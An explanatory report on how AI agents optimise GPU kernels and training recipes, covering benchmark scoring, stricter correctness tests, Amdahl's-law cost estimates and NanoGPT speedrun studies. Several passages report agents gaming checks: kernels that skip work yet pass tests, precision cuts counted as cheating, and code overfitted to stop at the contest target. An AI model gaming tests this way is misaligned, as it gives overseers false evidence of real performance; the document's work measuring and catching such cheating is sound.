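METR's average speedup cannot fall below 1×, because METR used the original code whenever every attempt was slower. This is a reasonable measure of what a user would gain, since users can also keep their original code. METR estimated that optimising a task with OpenAI's o3-mini paid for itself once the program had run for 27 hours on an H100. But the starting code was simple PyTorch, which METR considered typical of small research groups and much easier to improve than a large developer's code.

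SOL-ExecBench also compares each kernel with an estimate of the hardware limit:

**score = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol))**

Here t_b is the time of the baseline, t_k the time of the new kernel and t_sol the time a perfect kernel would take. Matching the baseline gives a score of 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1. The median score in the Cursor and Nvidia run was 0.56, so a typical kernel closed only about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the limit. CompoundingKernel averaged 0.82 on both single and fused operations in November 2026, and a kernel with that score has closed 78% of the gap.

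### How many gains survive stricter tests

Zhang and colleagues re-examined KernelBench results with a different baseline and correctness test. The original baseline multiplied matrices without Tensor Cores, which PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. A generated kernel could therefore look fast just by calling Nvidia's standard matrix library with Tensor Cores enabled. The original test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1. They added larger, smaller and negative versions of these inputs and required the outputs to match more closely.

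They tested seven language models on H200 chips and kept the fastest correct kernel from five independent attempts at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a mean speed-up of 1.43× under the original rules and 0.88×, a slowdown, under the stricter ones. On chains of operations, the fairer baseline reduced the speed-up from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter correctness test then lowered it to 0.85×. The test had a larger effect on single operations, where it reduced the speed-up from 1.37× to 1.17× before the baseline was changed.

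GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, so a user who kept only the faster kernels would benefit. It also reached a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations in a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback between attempts, so their figures do not show how much of an agent system's gains would remain. They expected feedback to improve the results, but thought it could also give models more chances to tailor kernels to the tests.

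The new inputs address only some of the weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness test. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured the rest by mutation analysis, which plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many a test detects. The researchers planted thousands of faults in kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and kept 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. The official test missed 16.9% of them.

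| Type of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a plus sign changed to a minus | 8.7% |
| Wrong position in the data | 14.4% |
| Mistakes at the edges of the data | 22.9% |
| Threads that fail to wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Too little numerical precision | 78.6% |

These percentages describe planted faults, so they do not mean that 16.9% of accepted agent-written kernels are wrong. The result for precision is still worrying, because reducing precision can make a kernel faster. Qu and colleagues encountered this problem when an early kernel with a 5.73× speed-up passed the official tests, but its rounding errors grew too large on data of other sizes. Fixing it reduced the speed-up to 4.17×, although later versions reached 15.20×.

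The tolerance can be too loose for the test to catch wrong kernels. One KernelBench task calculates 393,216 probabilities that must add up to one. The average correct value is about 0.0000025, but the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. Testing with more extreme inputs can reject correct kernels, because their outputs may then differ through rounding alone. Du and colleagues reconstructed one published testing method that used such inputs, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

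Two carefully selected inputs per task detected 98.0% of the faults, while the official test's five random inputs detected 83.1%. The selected inputs detected 94.8% of the faults that the researchers had not used to choose them. Dai and colleagues also used five random inputs per task, and nobody has yet published a re-test of their kernels under the stricter rules. Better inputs don't fix another weakness of comparing outputs. *KernelMutate* (2026) warns that a program can pass even though the test never ran its custom code.

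Some candidate kernels pass the correctness test and record fast times while skipping part of the task. One kernel that Zhang and colleagues caught appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Nvidia's team rejected 589 submissions from its own agents on SOL-ExecBench, or 14.5% of the total, for such tricks. Qu and colleagues also found them during their run and added new checks before submitting any kernels. Careful testing removes most of these cases. After tightening the rules, Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in four of them.

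### Comparisons with expert kernels

In early 2025, METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new requirements. Results from 2026 are much stronger, but several of the best-known do not compare agents with experts.

Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that agents wrote every line of their contest kernels for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Among 245 submissions, it took first and third place in two categories where agents worked on their own, and second place in one where people directed them. Entrants in all these categories used agents, so the ranking does not compare the kernels with an expert's unaided work. The team's account also gives no speed-ups.

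CompoundingKernel's three first places on 11 November 2026 have a similar limitation, since they rank its kernels only against other public submissions. The 4.40× speed-up is relative to PyTorch, and Qu and colleagues expect a smaller gain in real services, which already use expert-tuned kernels. Their system was weakest on plain matrix multiplication and complete model layers.

Lin and colleagues compared two of their kernels with expert code. An attention kernel was 84% faster than the version in FlashInfer, a specialist library. A matrix multiplication kernel ran at 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library, although it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS on some small inputs.

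*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. One agent plans a kernel's overall structure and another writes the code. Once a kernel passes its tests, the system can use it as the starting point for another round of design. The abstract reports that the kernels matched or beat their "expert reference" in 25 of 29 configurations and were 10% faster on average. But in seven of those configurations, the reference was a kernel from another AI system, which ForgeKernel beat by an average of 39.4%. In the 22 comparisons with expert libraries, it matched or beat the library in 18, came within 1% in three more, and was 1.6% faster on average.

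The system may have benefited from the expert's design, because it could run, profile and disassemble the expert kernel, though not see its source code. It also aimed only for parity in these tests and stopped once it reached it, so the average gain might have been higher if it had continued. However, the paper reports the best run for each configuration, and single runs can vary widely. In a test of the system's components, one kernel went from level with the expert version to 10% behind when the disassembled code was withheld, while another went from 1.5% behind to 16% ahead.

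Further optimisation produced larger gains on a few operations. A general-purpose agent with 24 hours and no reference kernel wrote a version of a recent attention operation called GDN that was 82.6% faster than the expert library's. Another round of optimisation with ForgeKernel made it about twice as fast as the library's. On a more common form of attention, the same two steps gave a gain of about 29%. Agents therefore appear to roughly match expert libraries on average and clearly beat them on some newer operations, but older operations such as matrix multiplication remain harder to improve.

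There is less evidence about kernels for training. METR, PyTorch, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the forward pass, in which a model produces its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. ForgeKernel started from the expert version of the backward kernel for GDN and made it about 3% faster.

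## How much a faster kernel saves on a training run

A faster kernel shortens only the part of a training run spent in that kernel, so doubling its speed cuts the cost of the run by less than half. To estimate the saving in dollars, a developer needs to know what share of the run's time the kernel takes. At Google, a 23% speed-up to one of the kernels used to train Gemini shortened training by 1%.

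### Amdahl's law

Suppose a run takes one unit of time and a kernel accounts for a share f of it. If the kernel becomes s times faster, its part shrinks from f to f/s, while the remaining 1 − f stays the same. The new run time is (1 − f) + f/s, so

**speed-up of the whole run = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

This is Amdahl's law. With f = 0.6 and s = 1.38, the mean speed-up in the Cursor and Nvidia run, the new run time is 0.4 + 0.435 = 0.835 of the original, or 16.5% shorter. The $694 million run in the earlier example would cost about $580 million, and its utilisation would rise from 40% to 48%. Even if these kernels took no time, the run would need 40% of its original time.

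Repeating the improvement saves less each time. After the first speed-up, the kernels account for 52% of the shorter run time, so making them another 1.38 times faster cuts that time by 14.3%.

A benchmark average can't simply replace s in the formula, because benchmarks usually weight every task equally, while a training run spends far more time on some operations than on others. In the invented run below, the three kinds of kernel have a geometric mean speed-up of 1.38×.

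| Part of the run | Share of time before | Speed-up | Share of original time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 55% | 1.00× | 55.0% |
| Attention | 15% | 1.32× | 11.4% |
| Small memory-bound operations | 10% | 2.00× | 5.0% |
| Communication and waiting | 20% | 1.00× | 20.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 91.4% |

With uneven speedups across kernels, the run becomes 8.6% shorter. It would be 22% shorter if every kernel ran 1.38 times faster. The uneven case is more realistic because agents have so far sped up newer operations the most and plain matrix multiplication the least.

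The law also assumes that the parts of a run happen one after another, but chips often exchange data while they calculate. If a calculation takes 60 milliseconds and a transfer running alongside it takes 50, making the calculation 1.38 times faster cuts it to 43 milliseconds. The chip must still wait for the transfer to finish, so the step becomes 10 milliseconds shorter instead of 17.

### A Gemini training kernel

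Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. A matrix multiplication kernel has to divide large matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. Google DeepMind assigned its AlphaEvolve agent to improve the rule that chooses the blocks. The agent tuned the rule on half of the shapes engineers had collected from real use, and the other half served as a test. The multiplication didn't change, so the agent could not gain speed by computing the wrong answer.

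The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had designed, and it reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law gives the kernel's original share of the run:

**f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.053**

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the run's time. If "23% faster" means that it took 23% less time, its share was 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% reduction matters more, because a true reduction of 0.5% to 1.5% would put the share between about 3% and 8%.

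On a $694 million run, a 1% saving is worth about $7 million, which would easily justify days of automated search. But further work on this kernel could not save much more than another 4%. Larger savings require improvements to many kernels. If agents made every kernel 23% faster and kernels took 80% of the run, training time would fall by 15%. A 23% speedup on every kernel is optimistic, because experts have already spent years on the operations that take the most time.

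Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It credits AlphaEvolve with doubling the training speed of one of the largest transformer models at Klarna, a payments company. At Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, the agent made models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster to train and run. The report doesn't describe the code the agent started from or attribute the gains to kernels. Klarna's model also improved in quality, which faster kernels alone would not explain, so the agent probably changed the model or its training method as well.

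### Results at Meta and LinkedIn

Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels mainly for the models that choose which advertisements people see. The paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain is for the backward pass of a normalisation step on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. If that step took 2% of a training run, the faster kernel would shorten the run by 1.9%.

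Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) gives results for whole models. The system raised training throughput (examples processed per second) by more than 25% for an ads model on the MTIA chip. In inference (running a finished model), it raised throughput by more than 60% for an ads model called Andromeda on Nvidia chips. The inference result is more convincing because the original model already used torch.compile and the chip makers' libraries. The post doesn't state the baseline for the training result, and software for a young chip such as MTIA may have left more room for improvement.

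By Amdahl's law, these gains must have come from kernels that took up a large share of the running time. A 25% rise in throughput means 20% less time per example. Speeding up a kernel can save at most the time it used to take, so the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have accounted for at least a fifth of the training time. By the same reasoning, the replaced inference kernels must have accounted for at least 37.5% of inference time.

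LinkedIn maintains Liger Kernel, an open-source collection of kernels for training language models. ZenML's *AI Agents Accelerating GPU Kernel Engineering for LLM Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of LinkedIn's account, describes agents that write new kernels, fit existing ones to new models and speed up slow ones. One agent found that the backward pass of a normalisation kernel used 115 registers per thread, so the chip could keep only an eighth of its possible threads active. The agent reordered the calculation, which made the backward pass 3.35 times faster for very wide models. The forward and backward passes together became 59% faster.

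The largest saving came from one of LinkedIn's internal recommendation models. An agent wrote one kernel for an averaging operation in the model's encoder, and the encoder's time per step fell from 400 to 40 milliseconds. The time for a whole training step fell from 1.12 to 0.39 seconds, and training jobs used 64.7% fewer GPU-hours.

However, the encoder accounts for only about half of this saving. It took 36% of the original step, so a tenfold speed-up should have reduced the step to 0.76 seconds. ZenML also mentions torch.compile, which may explain some of the remaining 0.37 seconds saved, but gives no breakdown. A tenfold gain from one kernel suggests that the original code was very inefficient.

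| Model | Use | Reported result | Baseline | Cut in chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Training | 1% less training time | Expert-designed rule | 1% |
| Meta's ads model on MTIA | Training | Over 25% more throughput | Not stated | Over 20% |
| Klarna's transformer | Training | Twice the speed | Not stated | 50% |
| LinkedIn's recommendation model | Training | 1.12 s to 0.39 s per step | Existing internal code | 65% |
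| Meta's Andromeda on Nvidia chips | Inference | Over 60% more throughput | torch.compile and vendor libraries | Over 37% |

All these figures come from the companies themselves. The Gemini result is the most relevant to the cost of a frontier system, and it is by far the smallest. However, it covers only one kernel, so it does not measure everything agents could save on such a run. The other training results show that agents can cut costs a great deal when nobody has already optimised the code thoroughly, but the largest developers are less likely to have such code.

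### The hardware ceiling

No kernel can run faster than the chip allows. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, describe a tool that calculates this limit from a program's source code. The basic formula is

**minimum time = max(FLOP / peak FLOP per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)**

The fastest possible kernel calculates and moves data at the same time, so it takes as long as the slower of the two. One task in Nvidia's kernel benchmark combines a matrix multiplication with an addition. On a B200, moving the task's 126 MB of data takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so no kernel can do this calculation in less than 0.06 milliseconds.

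A kernel's maximum speed limits s, its speedup in Amdahl's law. If kernels that run at half their maximum speed take up 60% of a run's time, bringing all of them to full speed shortens the run by 30%.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced this benchmark, found that typical kernels run far slower than the hardware allows. A kernel could be 10 times faster than the PyTorch version and still take more than 10 times the minimum time. Across all tasks, the speed-up over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how far a kernel remained from the hardware limit. An agent restricted to PyTorch code achieved a median score of 0.732 relative to the original programs, which means it closed about 63% of the gap to the limit. Nvidia then made this improved code the benchmark's baseline, so later scores, such as CompoundingKernel's 0.82, measure improvement over faster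 code.

Huang and colleagues compared the best times achieved on this benchmark by June 2026 with the calculated minimums. On average, the fastest kernels took 10 to 11 times as long as the minimum for ordinary single and fused operations, 19 times as long for a set of inference kernels and 36 times as long for kernels that use low-precision numbers. If these gaps represented real savings, kernel work could cut costs far more than the utilisation figures in the earlier examples allow.

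Much of the gap probably can't be closed, because the simple formula assumes that a kernel needs to fetch each number only once, and a chip's fast memory is often too small for that. On KernelBench's single operations, ordinary PyTorch took 4.3 times the simple formula's minimum time, but only 1.9 times the minimum that Huang and colleagues calculated after allowing for limited fast memory. Chips also slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits, and starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, which can make up most of the running time of a small task.

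With torch.compile, KernelBench's 50 larger programs took 47.7 times as long as the simple minimum, yet the profiler-guided search by Poddar and colleagues made programs at this level only 1.07 times faster on average. The two tests used different chips and compiler settings, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the formula greatly overstates what kernel work alone can achieve. Large training runs also start closer to the limit than these benchmarks do, because most of their arithmetic is big matrix multiplications, which use the chip efficiently.

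The minimum time also applies only to one way of doing a calculation. For example, one attention method from DeepSeek multiplies a chain of four matrices. Multiplying them in the best order takes about half as many FLOP as working from left to right and gives mathematically the same result. An agent that can rewrite the mathematics can therefore lower the minimum time, which a search limited to faster code for the original steps cannot do.

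### Time lost outside kernels

A chip in a large cluster spends part of a run waiting. During each training step, the chips have to combine the weight changes they calculated from different parts of the batch. When a model is too large for one chip, they also have to pass intermediate results to one another. One slow chip can hold up all the others, and some chips sit idle when the work is divided unevenly.

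Breakdowns stop the calculation altogether. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes. Developers regularly save the model's state so they can resume from a recent point, but they still lose the work done since the last save and the time it takes to restart. At three minutes per failure, those losses would take up more than a tenth of the run.

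Suppose that kernels reach 60% of peak speed while running, and that the chips spend a third of the run waiting. Utilisation is then 40%, as in the earlier example. A kernel agent that raised the kernels to 75% of peak would increase utilisation to 46%. Halving the waiting time instead would increase it more, to 48%.

Agents can also reduce idle time. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. The old rule sometimes left a machine with free processors but no free memory, or the reverse, so it couldn't accept another job. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That gain is across all of Google's work, so it doesn't translate directly into a shorter training run.

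### Lower-precision arithmetic

Storing each number in fewer bits raises the maximum speed the hardware allows. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one, so the chip can move twice as many per second, and its arithmetic units can process more of them at once. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, note that a kernel using 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic can run in less time than an estimate based on 32-bit numbers. Recent Nvidia chips also support a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor.

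In the cost identity, lower precision raises peak FLOP per second. Suppose the invented run in the table above switches to a number format that doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, which takes 55% of the time. The run becomes 27.5% shorter, and its cost falls from $694 million to $503 million. But because the chip's peak speed has doubled, utilisation falls from 40% to about 28%. A cheaper run can therefore have lower utilisation, and comparing utilisation between runs means little unless the runs use the same number format.

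Rounding errors limit how far a developer can lower the precision. If these errors make training less stable or raise the final loss, the run needs more FLOP to reach the same capability, which offsets part of the saving. Agents tend to lower the precision whether or not a task permits it. This was the most common form of cheating that Lin and colleagues detected in the SOL-ExecBench submissions, and it accounted for 259 kernels, or 6.4% of the total. A developer can determine whether the same change is a legitimate saving only by testing the training run itself. All 33 tasks in the benchmark's low-precision category cover only the forward pass, so success on them is weak evidence about training.

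### Software for other chips

A cheaper chip lowers the price term in the cost identity, but it makes the run cheaper only if good software exists for it. Suppose a chip with the same peak speed as the one in the earlier example rents for $1.40 an hour instead of $2. If poor kernels hold its utilisation at 25%, the run costs $778 million, compared with $694 million on the more expensive chip. Better kernels that raise utilisation to 40% cut the cost to $486 million. The run costs less on the cheaper chip once its utilisation passes 28%.

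Kernel work can save more on a poorly supported chip than on an Nvidia one. Developers can't reuse Nvidia kernels unchanged on other chips, because each chip has its own memory layout and instructions. According to the KernelEvolve paper, adapting one kernel to another platform takes an expert two to eight weeks, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta planned four generations of its MTIA chip within two years.

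Missing kernels cause worse problems than slow ones. Meta's ads models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if a chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers or postpone using the chip. In one inference system, the extra servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. An agent can make a chip usable by writing the missing kernel, even if that kernel is not especially fast.

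Documentation for Meta's MTIA chip is private, so no public language model has learned to program it from training data. Meta therefore gives KernelEvolve a library of manuals, instruction lists and optimisation advice to consult as it works. For example, when a profiler shows that data is arriving too slowly, the system looks up the description of the chip's memory. For a new chip, engineers need to assemble documents instead of writing thousands of kernels.

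*KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. The system writes most of its kernels in Triton, a language that compilers can translate for all three kinds of chip. AMD has also built an agent, GEAK, which writes Triton kernels for AMD's MI250 and MI300X chips. These results make it more plausible that a developer could switch suppliers, which might limit what Nvidia can charge.

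A frontier training run would be a much harder test, because it also needs software that lets tens of thousands of chips exchange data and recover from failures, which correct kernels for individual operations do not provide. Meta's training result on MTIA is also weak evidence about the cost of training a large language model on the same chips, because it is for an advertising model, and much of the work in such models is looking up stored data.

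## How agents search for better training runs

Agents look for better training-run designs much as they look for faster kernels, but they have to train a model to test each idea, and the result depends partly on chance. By November 2026, agents had become good at combining and tuning known methods. They had found only small improvements to training code that people had already spent two years optimising, and little that was fundamentally new.

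### What a developer can change

With the training text split into batches, the earlier formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, becomes

**FLOP ≈ 6 × N × B × S**

where N is the number of weights, B the number of tokens in each batch and S the number of steps, each of which uses one batch. A model with 124 million weights that trains for 3,242 steps on batches of about 524,000 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 400 million times less than the $694 million run in the earlier example, which is why agents can afford to train thousands of such models.

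| Choice | What it determines | How it affects the FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the model arranges its weights, and which of them it uses for each token | Can reduce the calculation per token or the number of tokens needed |
| Optimiser | How the computer turns the calculated corrections into changes to the weights | A better optimiser needs fewer steps |
| Learning-rate schedule | How large those changes are at each stage of training | Very small changes waste steps, and very large ones make training unstable |
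| Batch size | How much text the model processes before each change | Larger batches need fewer steps, but past a certain size the steps fall more slowly than the batch grows, so the total FLOP rises |
| Data mixture | Which texts the model sees, and in what proportions | With better text, the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given score |

These choices affect one another. A new optimiser usually needs its own learning rate, so testing it at the old rate can make a better optimiser look worse. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an account of two weeks of agent experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that the agents sometimes dropped promising methods too early because they adjusted a new optimiser's special settings without first retuning the learning rate.

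### The search loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simple version of the loop called autoresearch. An agent edits a 630-line training script and trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if the model's loss on unseen text falls and undoes it otherwise. The script measures loss per byte of text, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently, according to Garry's List. *AutoKernel*, whose loop copies this design, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

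More careful systems add two stages, repeating promising results and re-testing old ones:

1. The agent proposes a change, based on earlier results or published work.
2. It trains a small model with the change.
3. It compares the loss with that of the current best recipe.
4. If the change looks promising, it repeats the run with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights.
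5. It keeps the change only if the average improvement is larger than chance would explain.
6. After several additions, it removes each one in turn to check that it still helps.

An agent that tests each change only once can easily mistake luck for improvement. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later and larger experiment, the target was a loss of 3.28. A recipe counted as a success if it averaged below 3.27859 over eight runs, which a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would do by chance about once in a thousand attempts. If the variation between runs follows a normal distribution, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013. An agent that tried 100 useless changes once each could then expect the luckiest to look about 0.003 better than the original, more than twice the required margin.

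METR (2026) saw this when it ran six agents on a similar task. The agents' own scores showed progress for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final recipes.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed that improvements overlap, which is why removing old changes matters. In Prime Intellect's two-week experiment, the agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removing and retuning components in the best recipe cut about 20 of its roughly 2,950 training steps, because some components had been making it worse.

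### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most public tests of this kind of research use the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They can change the architecture, optimiser, batch size and kernels, but not the stream of training or test data, so the contest is little help in studying better data.

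Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and made training about 33 times faster.

| Date | Training time | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Newer architecture, tuned learning rate |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | New optimiser, Muon |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | More architectural changes, faster code |
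| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Many smaller changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many smaller changes |

According to the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stalled near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. Most of the changes behind this drop had not been published elsewhere.

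Some speedrun ideas have also proved useful outside the contest. GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, were trained with Muon. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that his nanochat project could train a model to beat GPT-2's benchmark score in about three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. He said many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

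In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by where their ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7× | FlashAttention 3, a library of attention kernels |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | A pattern of shortcut connections from another type of network |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | Muon |

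These factors multiply, so known ideas account for about 20× of the total. METR also judged how obvious each idea was, and the simpler ones, such as switching to a new library or tuning a setting, account for about 21×. One record gained 30% largely by adopting a newly released PyTorch tool for attention.

An agent that only applies published methods could therefore make a lot of progress on neglected code, but it would have a harder time with code that experts have already worked on. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. METR's July study also found that an invented change took about eight times as much human work as a copied one for each 1% of speed-up. That figure is rough, because METR had a language model estimate the hours from the code and discussions behind each record.

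The official history credits AI agents with a share in four of the 77 records. All four agents were custom systems built by companies. METR classified their ideas as shallow to moderate, but it found the four records similar to a random sample of recent human ones, so they aren't evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. The most striking idea came from Station, an agent system built by Dualverse AI, which found that one of the settings had had no effect in the compiled code for months. The history also credits a person for each of the four records, and nobody has published how much those people directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

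The human records also don't show failed attempts. METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them, and both spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, mostly using one GPU at a time, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

### Reproducing and extending human records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to match the next. They scored each attempt as

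**fraction recovered = (t₁ − t_agent) / (t₁ − t₂)**

where t₁ is the training time of the record the agent started from, t₂ that of the next human record and t_agent that of the agent's code. If people had cut the time from 100 seconds to 90 and the agent reached 98, it would score 20%.

The study tested four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, on 19 records, using several search methods and kinds of hint. It included 6,840 agent runs, each limited to 20 versions of the code. Without hints, no combination of model and search method averaged more than 20%. Hints raised the scores, but agents often failed to reproduce an improvement even from a detailed description. Making 20 separate attempts and keeping the best generally worked at least as well as building on earlier attempts, so these agents gained little from their own results.

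Later tests gave agents more time and harder starting points. Intology, a company that built one of the agents credited with a speedrun record, ran a test called NanoGPT-Bench in which agents worked for about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months, according to Prime Intellect's summary.

METR's July study started from record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. Claude Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5% faster than the starting code, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. These gains are similar to those from one or two typical human records, and METR estimated that people could have produced them for a few thousand dollars of labour.

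Opus 4.8 made most of its gain by giving more of the run to a final stage with longer passages of text, which let it cut about 60 of 1,450 steps. GPT-5.5 studied how long each step took and rewrote the code that loads the training text. The speedrun's maintainer called this the "coolest" of the changes.

The maintainer would have rejected other changes because they were too closely fitted to the contest. For example, Opus 4.8's code kept training past the planned end of the run and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5's code stopped updating some of the weights once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. But he considered most of these changes less useful for other models, because the agents had mainly tuned settings.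 GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, most of them different values of the same few settings.

The company Recursive reported larger gains from a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed records on three benchmarks in June.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
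| NanoChat autoresearch | Loss per byte after five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean kernel score | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The speedrun result is a 2.8% improvement, about twice what METR's best agent achieved, although from a different starting point. Qu and colleagues' CompoundingKernel has since beaten the kernel score.

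The previous best recipe for Karpathy's autoresearch task came from a public project involving several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's recipe was about 1.3 times as fast as that one at training a model to the loss reached in Karpathy's original overnight run. One of the biggest gains came from improving how the model used the last few tokens it had read. Recursive measured these results itself but published material from the runs so that others could check them.

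Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer without most modern refinements. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's result. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have discovered the refinements itself, because its language models may have learned about them in training. But a developer with outdated code would save just as much whether its agent recalled a good method or invented it.

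### Research with and without human ideas

Prime Intellect's two experiments used a different track of the speedrun, one that counts training steps instead of time. On this track, contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and starting weights.

In the first experiment, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had two weeks of idle computing time. They did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, while the best human recipe at the time needed 2,990.

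The agents relied heavily on human work for these results. They could read the contest's public proposals, and both of the final recipes used Contra-Muon, an optimiser that a human contestant had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent, which then checked the proposals again. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

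The agents also needed supervision. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken a rule or spent too long on one method. Claude repeatedly wrote that it had run out of ideas and stopped, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first session. GPT-5.5 kept working, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

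For the second experiment, published in August, Prime Intellect removed the agents' internet access. It made 153 runs with 18 language models, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better one existed but not what it was. The best human claim by then was 2,600 steps, so an agent that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap. The table shows the best run for six of the models.

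| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

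GPT-5.5 did far worse here than in May, when it had human proposals to read. It also had much more time in May and could build on both agents' earlier work, so the lack of proposals explains only part of the difference. Fable 5 had no internet access and still beat the best result from May by about 200 steps. But newer models may have learned from papers published too late for older models to train on, and Prime Intellect could not remove that knowledge.

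The exact figures make the ranking look more certain than it is. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at the time. Fable 5's large final lead therefore came mostly after the first day, in a run that lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. Even so, Prime Intellect found that these two models led whether it compared runs by time, number of experiments or amount of text written.

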